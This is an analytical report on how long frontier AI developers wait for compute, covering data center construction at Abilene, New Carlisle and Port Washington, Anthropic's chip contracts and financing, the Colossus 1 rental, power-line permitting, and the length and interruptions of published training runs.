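The finishing date is less certain than the start. Epoch estimates June 2025 by assuming its usual five months for fit-out, so April is also possible. The first public confirmation came on October 17, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The lead time from the first land clearing is therefore between 14 and 20 months. Epoch's 16 months is the fairest figure to compare with Abilene's, because both counts then run from land clearing to working chips.

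Oracle's account of Abilene has a similar but smaller problem. Oracle says in its fact sheet that OpenAI's jobs went live "less than a year" after construction broke ground. But the first racks came in June 2025, more than a year after land clearing began on May 31, 2024, so Oracle must have counted from a later event.

Amazon also had electricity available nearby. Cleanview reports that the company built the campus without any new power plants or high-voltage lines by using grid capacity left over from the coal era. The grid still needed some work, and DataCenterNews puts Amazon's contribution to utility upgrades at $114 million. According to Cleanview, Amazon prefers such sites because they avoid years of transmission building, but it now has trouble finding more of them.

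By Epoch's count, only seven of the 32 planned buildings at New Carlisle were running in October 2025, though DataCenterNews describes the campus as "fully operational" that month. Four more followed in December, five in March 2026 and two in October 2026, bringing the total to 818,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projects the remaining 14 for March 2028, 49 months after land clearing began. That date is doubtful because Epoch assumes foundations in May 2026 but describes the ground as still bare in a satellite image from June 3.

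### The Abilene expansion that OpenAI dropped

From mid-2025, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe discussed expanding the Abilene campus from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. In September, Oracle and OpenAI announced a potential 600-megawatt expansion, but in March 2026 Bloomberg reported that they had dropped it. According to Bloomberg, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, the parties could not agree on financing and OpenAI kept changing its forecast of how much capacity it needed.

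Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but it defended the original eight buildings and a wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, neither of which Bloomberg had reported as canceled. Sachin Katti, who runs OpenAI's expansion of computing capacity, confirmed the main point of Bloomberg's report. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* quotes him as writing that the company had considered a larger Abilene site and "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

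The Information gave the wait for power as the "real reason", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Power at the expansion site was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, so OpenAI would have opened the new buildings with older hardware. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, since OpenAI could have tried to order the newer chips for Abilene. The delay would have mattered more combined with difficult financing, because lenders are unlikely to favor chips that are outdated before they start earning money.

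OpenAI left the expansion before construction finished, so the project has no lead time for the company. Average lead times from completed campuses leave out projects like this one, so they will be too optimistic for a developer that is only starting to negotiate.

By April 17, six weeks after Bloomberg's report, Microsoft had become Crusoe's new partner for the adjacent site, which Epoch AI puts at 900 megawatts. The 600 megawatts in the original announcement may be IT power only. The eight existing buildings have 824 megawatts of IT power and need about 1.2 gigawatts in total, and at the same ratio 600 megawatts of IT power would need almost 900. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* still described the lease to Microsoft as expected. If The Information was right about the power, Microsoft can't run anything there before about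 March 2027.

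## Anthropic's compute: ordering chips and renting finished clusters

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owns little of the hardware it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed about $321 billion of leases that hadn't started yet (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It gets some of its computing capacity from campuses that others build for it, such as Amazon's at New Carlisle, and some from existing clusters. Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus that ordered capacity takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. It waited less than a month for the finished cluster it took over in Memphis in May 2026.

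### From wafer to working rack

An AI chip passes through several factories before anyone can train a model on it.

1. **Wafer fabrication.** A chip factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, builds the processor's circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon.
2. **High-bandwidth memory.** Memory makers stack thin memory chips on top of one another, so that the processor can read data fast enough to stay busy. This can happen at the same time as step 1.
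3. **Packaging.** A specialized plant joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. It needs both parts, so a shortage of either one stops the line.
4. **Server assembly.** Manufacturers mount the packages on boards, add network and cooling parts, and test the finished rack.
5. **Delivery and installation.** Technicians connect the racks to power, coolant and each other.

As a rule of thumb, an advanced processor wafer spends about three months in the factory, and memory takes somewhat longer. Packaging and assembly each take weeks. The total is roughly half a year, about what Epoch AI assumes for a company that buys chips instead of renting them. Installation can be quick. The first Colossus cluster began training 19 days after its first rack arrived.

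These times don't include the customer's wait in the queue at each step. Suppliers rarely publish how long those queues are, so the best current figure is Anthropic's 12 to 18 months for the whole chain. If making the chips takes about half a year, the other six to twelve months are spent in queues or waiting for a building with power.

Electricity is probably the scarcest input at the moment. A dashboard at Stanford, built on Epoch AI's estimates, shows chip production growing by 45% a year, networking by 35%, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy capacity by only 15%. Global Data Center Hub also concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that power is the constraint on the company's projects. Among the chip parts, memory seems the most likely to run short, but this inference is weak because growth in bandwidth doesn't show how long buyers wait for memory.

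Anthropic's strategy, according to the prospectus, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Under this approach, which the company calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips separately. A building takes one to two years and the chips perhaps half of that, so Anthropic can choose its chips late without delaying the opening. Choosing late also avoids the problem that reportedly helped end OpenAI's Abilene expansion, where new buildings would have opened with old hardware. The risk is that the wait for chips grows longer than the remaining construction time, leaving the finished building empty.

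### The large orders

Dating the deals requires several sources. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists announcement dates, InterCapital gives capacities and delivery years, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the terms in the prospectus. The Fluidstack figures come from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and the first Colossus terms come from The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*.

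| Supplier | Announced | Promised | Delivered by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack (data centers) | November 2025 | 1.43 GW of IT power at five sites | First Anthropic Direct building in operation, possibly one of the five |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | November 18, 2025 | Contract term from November 2026 to May 2033 | Term only just starting |
| Google and Broadcom (TPUs) | April 6, 2026 | 3.5 to 5 GW; some in 2026, most from 2027 | First racks arriving by August |
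| Amazon (Trainium) | April 20, 2026 | Up to 5 GW; term from May 2026 to April 2036 | 818,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle, mostly from before this deal |
| SpaceX (Colossus) | May 6, 2026 | 220,000 GPUs within a month; later additions by December | About 325,000 GPUs due by the end of June |
| Nscale (Nvidia Vera Rubin) | No date in the list of terms | Term into 2033 | Unknown |

The Microsoft contract gives the clearest interval for an order, twelve months from announcement to the start of its term. The interval is still uncertain because the commitment later grew from $30 billion to at least $44.9 billion, and the start date may apply to the larger commitment.

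The TPU deal was announced in April, and the first racks followed in August. A chip takes longer than four months to make, so Broadcom must either have started production before the announcement or filled an earlier order first. Measuring the wait from the announcement rather than the purchase order therefore tends to make it look shorter than it was.

The accounting dates in a prospectus can also mislead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed $417 billion of compute deals on December 31, 2025. That date is the end of Anthropic's financial year, and the company signed most of the contracts later. Global Data Center Hub reads the same prospectus as showing that, on December 31, Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started.

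Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, was already in a draft of the prospectus, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had therefore signed before the public filing on October 26, 2026, but that isn't enough to calculate a lead time.

By October 2026, Anthropic had contracts for about 15 gigawatts of compute, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts were for specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). The remaining 5 to 9 gigawatts may still need a site search and an application for power.

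### How long the financing takes

In an August 2026 study, Epoch AI examined whether a shortage of money will slow the growth of computing capacity, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 12, 2026, Epoch could identify nearly $50 billion of debt for the program, so raising that sum took at most nine months.

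About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs. A new company borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loan. Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the chips, agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% annual interest. Investors charged 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, partly because it lacks Broadcom's support and partly because it is repaid last.

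Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that in early June banks were still selling investors shares of a loan of about $36 billion for TPUs. Epoch treated the financing as committed by mid-August. The loan took between two and four months to arrange if it belongs to the April agreement with Google and Broadcom, and longer if it belongs to an earlier order.

The lenders release the loan in about 16 stages, averaging about $2.2 billion each, over a little more than a year as racks arrive. Around $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027. Because financing and delivery overlap, the loan probably adds little to the wait for chips as long as each stage is paid on time.

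Financing matters more for the buildings' schedule. The five Fluidstack projects raised $15.2 billion before construction began, so any delay in the loan also delayed the start of work. The debt is about $10.6 million per megawatt of IT power, close to the $12 million that Epoch AI's manual assumes for the building, land and utility works. Lenders are therefore paying for nearly all of these costs, and a developer could hardly have started without them. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. Anthropic and Fluidstack saved time by using several developers who already had sites with grid connections and permits, so these steps didn't have to wait for the loan.

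Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But The Information named capital as the main bottleneck in its summary of a panel it hosted with executives from three cloud companies. In October 2026, Elon Musk also wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. Musk competes with those companies to sell computing capacity, so he has reason to portray them as unreliable.

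Both views can be right, because lenders still finance large orders guaranteed by a rich supplier but may not finance a smaller cloud company without such a guarantee. On October 26, the day after Musk's post, a group including Bank of America and Blackstone announced $63 billion to buy more Broadcom equipment for Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Broadcom is again covering part of the potential loss. Nscale, by contrast, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing for the capacity it owes Anthropic.

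### What happens when a site is late

Anthropic has to pay for most of the compute it has ordered, even if it doesn't use it. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Only a serious breach of contract by Amazon would release it. Reuters classed about 80% of the spending in an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

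Late delivery is the main exception. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic drop blocks of capacity that don't arrive. Anthropic can leave the Nscale contract if Nscale misses certain delivery or availability targets, and it pays only for capacity that it has received and accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion contract with Lambda, another cloud company, if Lambda doesn't secure its building lease in time. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays even the guaranteed minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver capacity.

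These clauses protect Anthropic's money but can't recover lost time. Suppose a supplier promises a cluster for January 2027, then says that month that it will be six months late. If Anthropic cancels and orders elsewhere, the replacement will take 12 to 18 months and arrive between January and July 2028, at least six months after the late cluster would have opened. Cancelling gets Anthropic a cluster sooner only if the delay exceeds a year or someone has a finished cluster to rent. The threat of cancellation may still help, since it gives the supplier a reason to hurry.

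The amended prospectus puts total commitments at about $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this either depends on a supplier securing financing, facilities or regulatory approval, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion before October 2027, so the capacity most likely to be delayed is mostly planned for late 2027 and beyond.

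### Taking over Colossus 1

By spring 2026 Anthropic couldn't wait a year for more computing capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for its business to grow about tenfold but was on course for 80-fold growth, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know the demand for it, and that those who buy too much lose money on idle machines.

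On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The cluster was already running, and Anthropic expected to have the chips within a month. In its June 12 prospectus, SpaceX described a larger deal, covering about 325,000 GPUs at both Memphis sites for $1.25 billion a month. The fee was lower in May and June while the capacity ramped up, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

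The two companies signed in May, and the fee for May implies that Anthropic received its first chips that month. Anthropic therefore began using them at most 25 days after the announcement, and the ramp was due to end 55 days after the announcement. The full quantity seems to have arrived, since SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identifies as Anthropic, paid an average of $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, more than the full June rate. These intervals exclude the negotiations, which may also have been short, since Musk said he had spent much of the week before the deal with senior Anthropic staff.

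An order with a delivery time of 12 to 18 months would have taken at least 14 times as long as those 25 days. The comparison is fair to Anthropic as a buyer, but it leaves out the time someone else had already spent building the cluster. Site work at Colossus 1 began on April 24, 2024, just over two years before the announcement.

The cluster was available because SpaceX had trouble using it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX's engineers ran into delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and their other data centers, and that the site's mixture of chip types made the problem worse. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes the cluster as unfit for training Grok, which is too strong as a general statement, since xAI trained Grok 3 there. In a mixed cluster, the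 faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. This is a handicap for a single large pretraining run but matters little when each group of chips serves its own users, which is mainly how Anthropic planned to use the site.

Getting compute this quickly was expensive. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Memphis sites are about $53,000 to $81,000 of capital per chip, so 325,000 chips would have cost $17 billion to $26 billion. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month covers that in 14 to 21 months, not counting SpaceX's costs for electricity and staff, and the contract runs for about three years. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this was one of the main reasons Anthropic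 went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Another was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

### Does renting remove the lag?

Renting a finished cluster in May 2026 spared Anthropic almost all of the delay. It probably helped the company's research too, even though the rented chips were for customers. Anthropic manages its capacity as a single pool, and serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. Moving customer requests to the rented chips in Memphis freed capacity elsewhere for training or experiments, although Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides the pool.

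Renting has already become slower. Between May and October, Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged their agreements to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived. Anthropic expects the last of it in December 2026, seven months after the first announcement. SpaceX was still adding chips at Colossus 2 during the autumn, so Anthropic is probably waiting for some of the capacity to be installed, as it would if it had ordered chips.

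A second developer looking for a large cluster in May would have found Colossus 1 taken. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing capacity lies outside the frontier developers, but most of that capacity presumably already has users, and few owners could release as much at once as Colossus 1 provides. Even if each of the 325,000 chips in Memphis were only as powerful as an H100, together they would equal nearly a fifth of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates for OpenAI. A developer can get capacity quickly by outbidding the current users, but those users then have to wait instead.

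The deal did not immediately add to the world's stock of chips. If some of the chips in Memphis had been idle, the deal got more use out of them, but a second deal for the same chips couldn't repeat that gain. Anthropic's rent may help SpaceX pay for more hardware, but that hardware still has to be manufactured and wait for power, which means a new lead time.

Anthropic could lose its rented capacity almost as quickly as it gained it. Under the October terms, either company can give 90 days' notice of termination once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Musk says SpaceX asked for the short term, and SpaceX told regulators that it could easily rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models. If SpaceX gives notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic will lose part of the capacity by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. Replacement capacity ordered on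 the day of the first notice would arrive in 2028, given Anthropic's usual wait of 12 to 18 months.

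## Port Washington, Wisconsin: buildings that wait for a power line

An AI developer that orders capacity for 2027 or 2028 often relies on a campus that is still under construction, and the buildings can be finished long before they have electricity. This may happen in Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee, where the data center developer Vantage is building a $15 billion campus called Lighthouse. Oracle will be the tenant, and the campus is part of OpenAI's Stargate plan. It is designed for 902 megawatts of IT power, about a tenth more than Abilene, and 1.3 gigawatts of total power.

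Work began in December 2025, and by September 2026 two of the four buildings were enclosed. TechRadar's *‘A meaningful risk’* reports that the power line to supply them still had no permit, because the state's review had just restarted. Oracle has promised its customers capacity in the second half of 2027. Aterio, a data center research firm, estimates that full power could come as late as April 2029.

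### The review that restarted

We Energies, the utility that will sell the campus its electricity, can't supply that much through its existing network. So it asked American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns most of the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, for a connection. ATC proposed up to five new substations and 90 to 111 miles of new or upgraded lines. It can't start building without a certificate from the Public Service Commission, a three-member state regulator.

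| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | ATC applies for the certificate |
| December 2025 | The commission finds the application complete |
| January to July 2026 | ATC files or refiles 564 documents |
| August 6, 2026 | The commission votes unanimously to withdraw its finding |
| September 10, 2026 | The commission closes the case without deciding on the project |
| Mid-September 2026 | ATC files a new application |

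The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's case page, *Ozaukee Co. Distribution Interconnection Project*, confirms the first two dates and the closing date. Two of the dates vary between documents. The commission's *Notice of Proceeding* (2026) dates the first application November 14, 2025, probably because ATC submitted a corrected version after two months of questions. TechRadar dates the second application September 18, but Kiefer (2026), in *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*, had already reported it on September 15. September 18 is probably the date that counts legally, since the commission's 30-day deadline for checking the new application fell on October 19.

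A finding of completeness lets the review begin and gives the commission 180 days to decide, which it can extend by another 180. If it misses the final deadline, the project could be approved by default. In this case the deadline was December 2026.

In 564 documents, ATC changed the routes, updated the costs and added temporary bypass lines to prevent outages during construction. The changes needed more environmental review than the deadline allowed. On July 1 an administrative law judge ordered ATC to list every change, and two weeks later he found that it hadn't complied. The commissioners could keep the existing deadline for a project whose scope they no longer trusted, or start again. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan* (2026) reports that both ATC and a ratepayer group believed the commission had not withdrawn such a finding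 in recent decades, and perhaps never had.

ATC called the revisions routine. Its lawyers pointed to a solar farm that the commission had approved despite a late redesign that moved an entire substation, according to Insight on Business' *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*. That approval gave ATC some reason to expect the same treatment. But a commission staff member testified that he couldn't recall a comparable case with as many revisions. The solar developer's single change was also presumably easier to follow.

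ATC had applied before the design was settled because the campus needed power by December 2027. Three of the substations were already in the regional grid operator's plans, but with a deadline about five years later, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Who Will Build Wisconsin’s Grid for New Data Centers?* (2026). ATC later lost all the time it had gained by applying early. The commission's chair, Summer Strand, blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations".

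The project's estimated cost also rose, from $1.36–1.64 billion in January to $2.48–2.72 billion in the new application. *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever* (Schulz, 2026) reports that about $1.1 billion of the new estimate is for equipment to keep the grid stable when the data center's demand swings. According to the application, Oracle will fund this equipment. Without it, the estimate is almost the same as in January.

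### When the power could arrive

Aterio published three scenarios, which ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* summarizes. All of them are forecasts.

| Aterio's scenario | Partial service | Full service (1.3 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast review | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base case | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Long review | June 2028 | April 2029 |

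The dates for full service depend on the commission's deadlines and ATC's construction schedule. ATC expects construction to start 31 days after the commission's order and to take about 17 months, according to its project page, *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project*. Suppose the commission finds the new application complete on October 19, 2026. If it decides within 180 days, the order comes in April 2027 and the line enters service in October 2028, as in Aterio's base case. If it takes nearly a year to decide, the order comes in October 2027 and service begins in April 2029.

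The long review is more likely. According to 张's *美国反对浪潮加剧！甲骨文又一巨型数据中心或因“通不了电”搁浅*, a Chinese news article about Aterio's research, the commission used its extension in every comparable large transmission case that Aterio examined, and it took 355 to 358 days to decide on lines of this voltage. Even April 2029 could be optimistic, because the first application took about three months to be complete, and in late November ATC's page still gave no date for a decision on the second.

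The construction schedule is also tight, with ATC planning to build the Port Washington project in 17 months. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Dodge County Distribution Interconnection Project* describes a much smaller ATC project, with about 30 miles of new and rebuilt lines at a lower voltage, that was expected to take 18 months.

In the long-review scenario, the restart accounts for about ten of the sixteen months of delay, and the other six were likely even without it. ATC's target of December 2027 originally assumed that construction could begin in May 2026, which left no room for an extended review. If the commission had approved the project at its last deadline, in December 2026, and construction had taken 17 months, the line would have entered service around June 2028. ATC still hoped to finish by the end of 2027, which would have meant building the line in about a year.

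The date of partial service matters more for the first training job than the date of full service. Vantage had asked for about 310 megawatts during 2027. At the campus's ratio of IT power to total power, that would run about 215 megawatts of computing equipment, slightly more than in the first two buildings at Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5. If the first stage of the line supplies that much and Oracle has installed and tested the equipment, serious training could begin almost a year before the campus has full power.

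At Abilene's pace, the first building would be ready in April 2027, 16 months after work began. In the long-review scenario, it would then stand without grid power for 14 months. Partial service would begin 30 months after construction started, nearly twice as long as Abilene took to get its first building ready.

### The permissions a large site needs

In the United States no single authority approves a data center, and most public permissions come from local or state bodies.

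| Permission | Who grants it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Varies; a court can cancel it years later |
| Stormwater and wetlands | Usually the state environmental agency | Under 4 months at Port Washington |
| Air permit for generators | Usually the state environmental agency | More than 9 months at Port Washington |
| Interconnection study | Utility or regional grid operator | About 2 years in PJM's region |
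| New transmission line | State utility commission | About 1 year in Wisconsin, then construction |

Many of the project's permits and reviews can run in parallel. Vantage filed its first stormwater application on August 22, 2025, and its air application a week later, shortly before ATC applied for the power line. Wisconsin DNR's *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*, the state environmental agency's page on the campus, shows that stormwater coverage came on December 11, the same month construction began. The agency was still processing the air permit the following June, so Vantage had been building for at least six months before it received that permit. Several state agencies review the power line for wetlands, farmland, highways and historic sites alongside the commission's case, according to a letter from the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin (2026).

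Most of the steps for supplying electricity have to happen in order. Engineers first do an interconnection study, which models how the new demand would affect the grid and which lines or substations it would require. The utility needs those results to design a new line properly, the commission can't review the design until it's finished, and crews can't build the line until the commission approves it.

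PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes northern Virginia, has proposed studying large loads and new power plants together in 12 months. PJM claims in its filing that this "should be twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around the end of 2028 at the earliest. The federal energy regulator still has to approve the plan, and a faster study doesn't shorten the construction that follows.

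An ordinary power line takes longer than the one in Port Washington. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Mill Road to Granville Transmission Line Project* gives October 2027 as the expected in-service date for another ATC line, three years after ATC applied. In Michigan, a utility filed its plan for a 55-mile line in November 2026. It must hold public meetings, wait six months, and apply, and the state then has a year to decide. WKAR's *Mid-Michigan powerline project narrows route options, begins state application process* (2026) reports that construction should start in 2030 and service in 2032. That line serves the regional grid rather than one customer that wants power quickly, which probably explains some of the gap between approval and construction.

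A developer can also lose a permission it already has. In March 2026 a Virginia court voided the rezoning for a planned corridor of 37 data centers because a county clerk had missed an email from the Washington Post in November 2023, according to Sightline Climate, a research firm. The county gave up its appeal two weeks later. At Port Washington, environmental groups have sued the state over the campus's permits. Urban Milwaukee's *WEC CEO Says Oracle Will Meet Tough Data Center Finance Rules* (2026) reports that Oracle may have to post more than $7 billion in collateral before We Energies will serve the campus, because Oracle's credit rating is low. The head of the utility's parent company doesn't expect this to delay construction.

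### Generating power on the site

A developer can avoid the wait for a power line by generating its own electricity, as xAI did with turbines in Memphis. Vantage isn't set up to do this at Port Washington. Its air permit application covers 45 emergency diesel generators, which together would produce 87 megawatts, less than 7% of what the campus will need. To run the campus without the grid, Vantage would have to find a gas supply, order a power plant and apply for a different air permit.

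It could still be worth the money. The Chinese article on Aterio's report puts the cost of delay at nearly $900 million of revenue a month. The figure appears to come from an estimate by Goldman Sachs that large cloud companies need about $11.6 billion a year of AI revenue per gigawatt to earn a 15% return. For 902 megawatts, that is

$11.6 billion × 0.902 ÷ 12 ≈ $870 million a month.

This is the revenue that would justify the investment, so Oracle's actual loss could be much smaller. Suppose a gas plant for the whole campus costs $2 million per megawatt, or $2.6 billion, and running it costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than buying from the grid. At full load the campus would use about 950,000 megawatt-hours a month, so using the plant would add $47 million to the monthly bill. If the campus needs the plant for only 16 months and can't sell it afterwards, the purchase price adds another $163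 million a month. The total is $210 million a month, about a quarter of the delayed revenue.

But if the chips haven't arrived yet or can go to another site, the main cost of waiting is the money tied up in the buildings. At 7% interest, $15 billion costs about $88 million a month, much less than the temporary power plant. On these assumptions, on-site power makes sense for a developer whose chips would otherwise sit idle, but not for one that only wants to fill an empty building sooner. A plant is easier to justify if the campus keeps it for backup or its owner can resell it.

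Turbines are also hard to get. On-site power can face its own delays, as at Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico. Oracle and its partner first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators, then switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. They filed an updated application in April 2026, and the state opened it to public comment around the start of June, according to Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026).

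The fuel cells still need gas, and AInauten's *Gas Pipeline for Proposed Oracle Data Center Delayed to 2027*, summarizing Bloomberg, reports that a key pipeline is delayed by nearly six months. Oracle has since sent a notice to a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl, which is developing the campus. ServerNews reports that Oracle wants to postpone its payments if the campus is late but doesn't intend to leave the project. SemiAnalysis expects a site that Oracle is developing with Stack Infrastructure, apparently this one, to slip to 2029. If so, the pipeline accounts for only a small part of the delay. On-site generation removed the need for a long power line but made the project depend on a pipeline, a new type of equipment and another state permit.

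### How common such delays are

Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers, may have to wait until the early 2030s for a grid connection at its site in Loughton, England. That is later than Aterio's slowest scenario for Port Washington.

Estimates of the share of 2026 US capacity that is running late commonly range from 30 to 50%. SynMax, a satellite-image analysis company, estimated that almost 40% of projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months, according to Delfineo (2026), which summarizes an April Financial Times article. This is a share of projects rather than megawatts, so a small late site counts as much as a large one. It is also a forecast made with more than eight months of the year left. A project that slips from September to January counts as late, although the delay is only four months.

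SemiAnalysis rejects the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 is late. It acknowledges many individual delays but points out that its model correctly predicted 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026 for CoreWeave, a cloud company, in line with CoreWeave's own guidance. One company's sites aren't enough to establish the national figure, and SemiAnalysis sells the model it is defending. But the example does show that a list of troubled projects is a poor sample, because sites that open on schedule rarely make the news.

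The causes of delay differ too, so faster grid approvals would fix only some of them. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of its sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Remote sites can also raise labor costs by up to 30%, according to the Financial Times article.

SynMax also estimated in April that more than 60% of the projects due in 2027 hadn't started construction. But at the pace of Abilene and New Carlisle, a campus that broke ground as late as August 2026 could still open its first buildings in December 2027 if it had electricity by then.

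## Training runs of known length, and why they do not last for years

Once a campus has power and working chips, the developer still has to train the model. Pretraining took between three weeks and two months in most runs whose length is public. The largest runs probably take longer, but the companies behind the leading closed models rarely disclose training times. Most good records come from developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A simple economic argument suggests that the longest sensible run is about nine months.

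### The documented runs

Two papers from 2024 are still among the most detailed records of training length. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes 54 days of a longer pretraining run for its largest model, on about 16,000 GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 54 days if every chip was in use throughout.

The later rows in the table come from *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center; *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI; *EngGPT2* (2026); and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection.

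| Model | Chips | Pretraining | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | about 16,000 | more than 54 days | 466 in 54 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 | 54 days | No return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Salamandra 7B (2025) | | 49 days | Mostly hardware faults |
| Salamandra 40B (2025) | | about 215 days, estimated during the run | Mostly hardware faults |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 512, then 1,024 | 45 days | Included in the 45 days |
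| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 | 23 days | |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 22 days | 103 restarts |

The length of a training run is a poor indicator of the model's size. EngGPT2 and Beam took almost the same time to train. Beam needed about 60 times as much computation, but Reflection trained it on twelve times as many chips, which were also much newer. The longest run in the table took seven months and produced a modest-sized model, on a new cluster that the developers later had to share with other users.

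None of these runs is close to the size of the largest ones. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters (the numbers inside the model that take part in each step) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For Beam, that gives

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 1/150 of the training compute of Grok 4. The table is therefore better evidence of how runs proceed than of how long the largest ones take.

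### Time lost to failures

In ordinary pretraining, one broken chip can stop the whole job. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and loses any work done since. Llama 3's run was interrupted 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, more than 90% of the time went into useful training, because software handled all but three of the interruptions without much human help.

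Reflection did worse at first. Only 77% of Beam's 21.9 days went into work that survived in the final model, and for 1.7 days the cluster was busy with something else. After a failure, the job typically resumed within ten minutes but took most of an hour to return to nearly full speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching that speed. Engineers fixed several problems before the last fifth of the run, when the useful share rose to 92%. If the share had been that high from the start, the run would have taken about 18 days.

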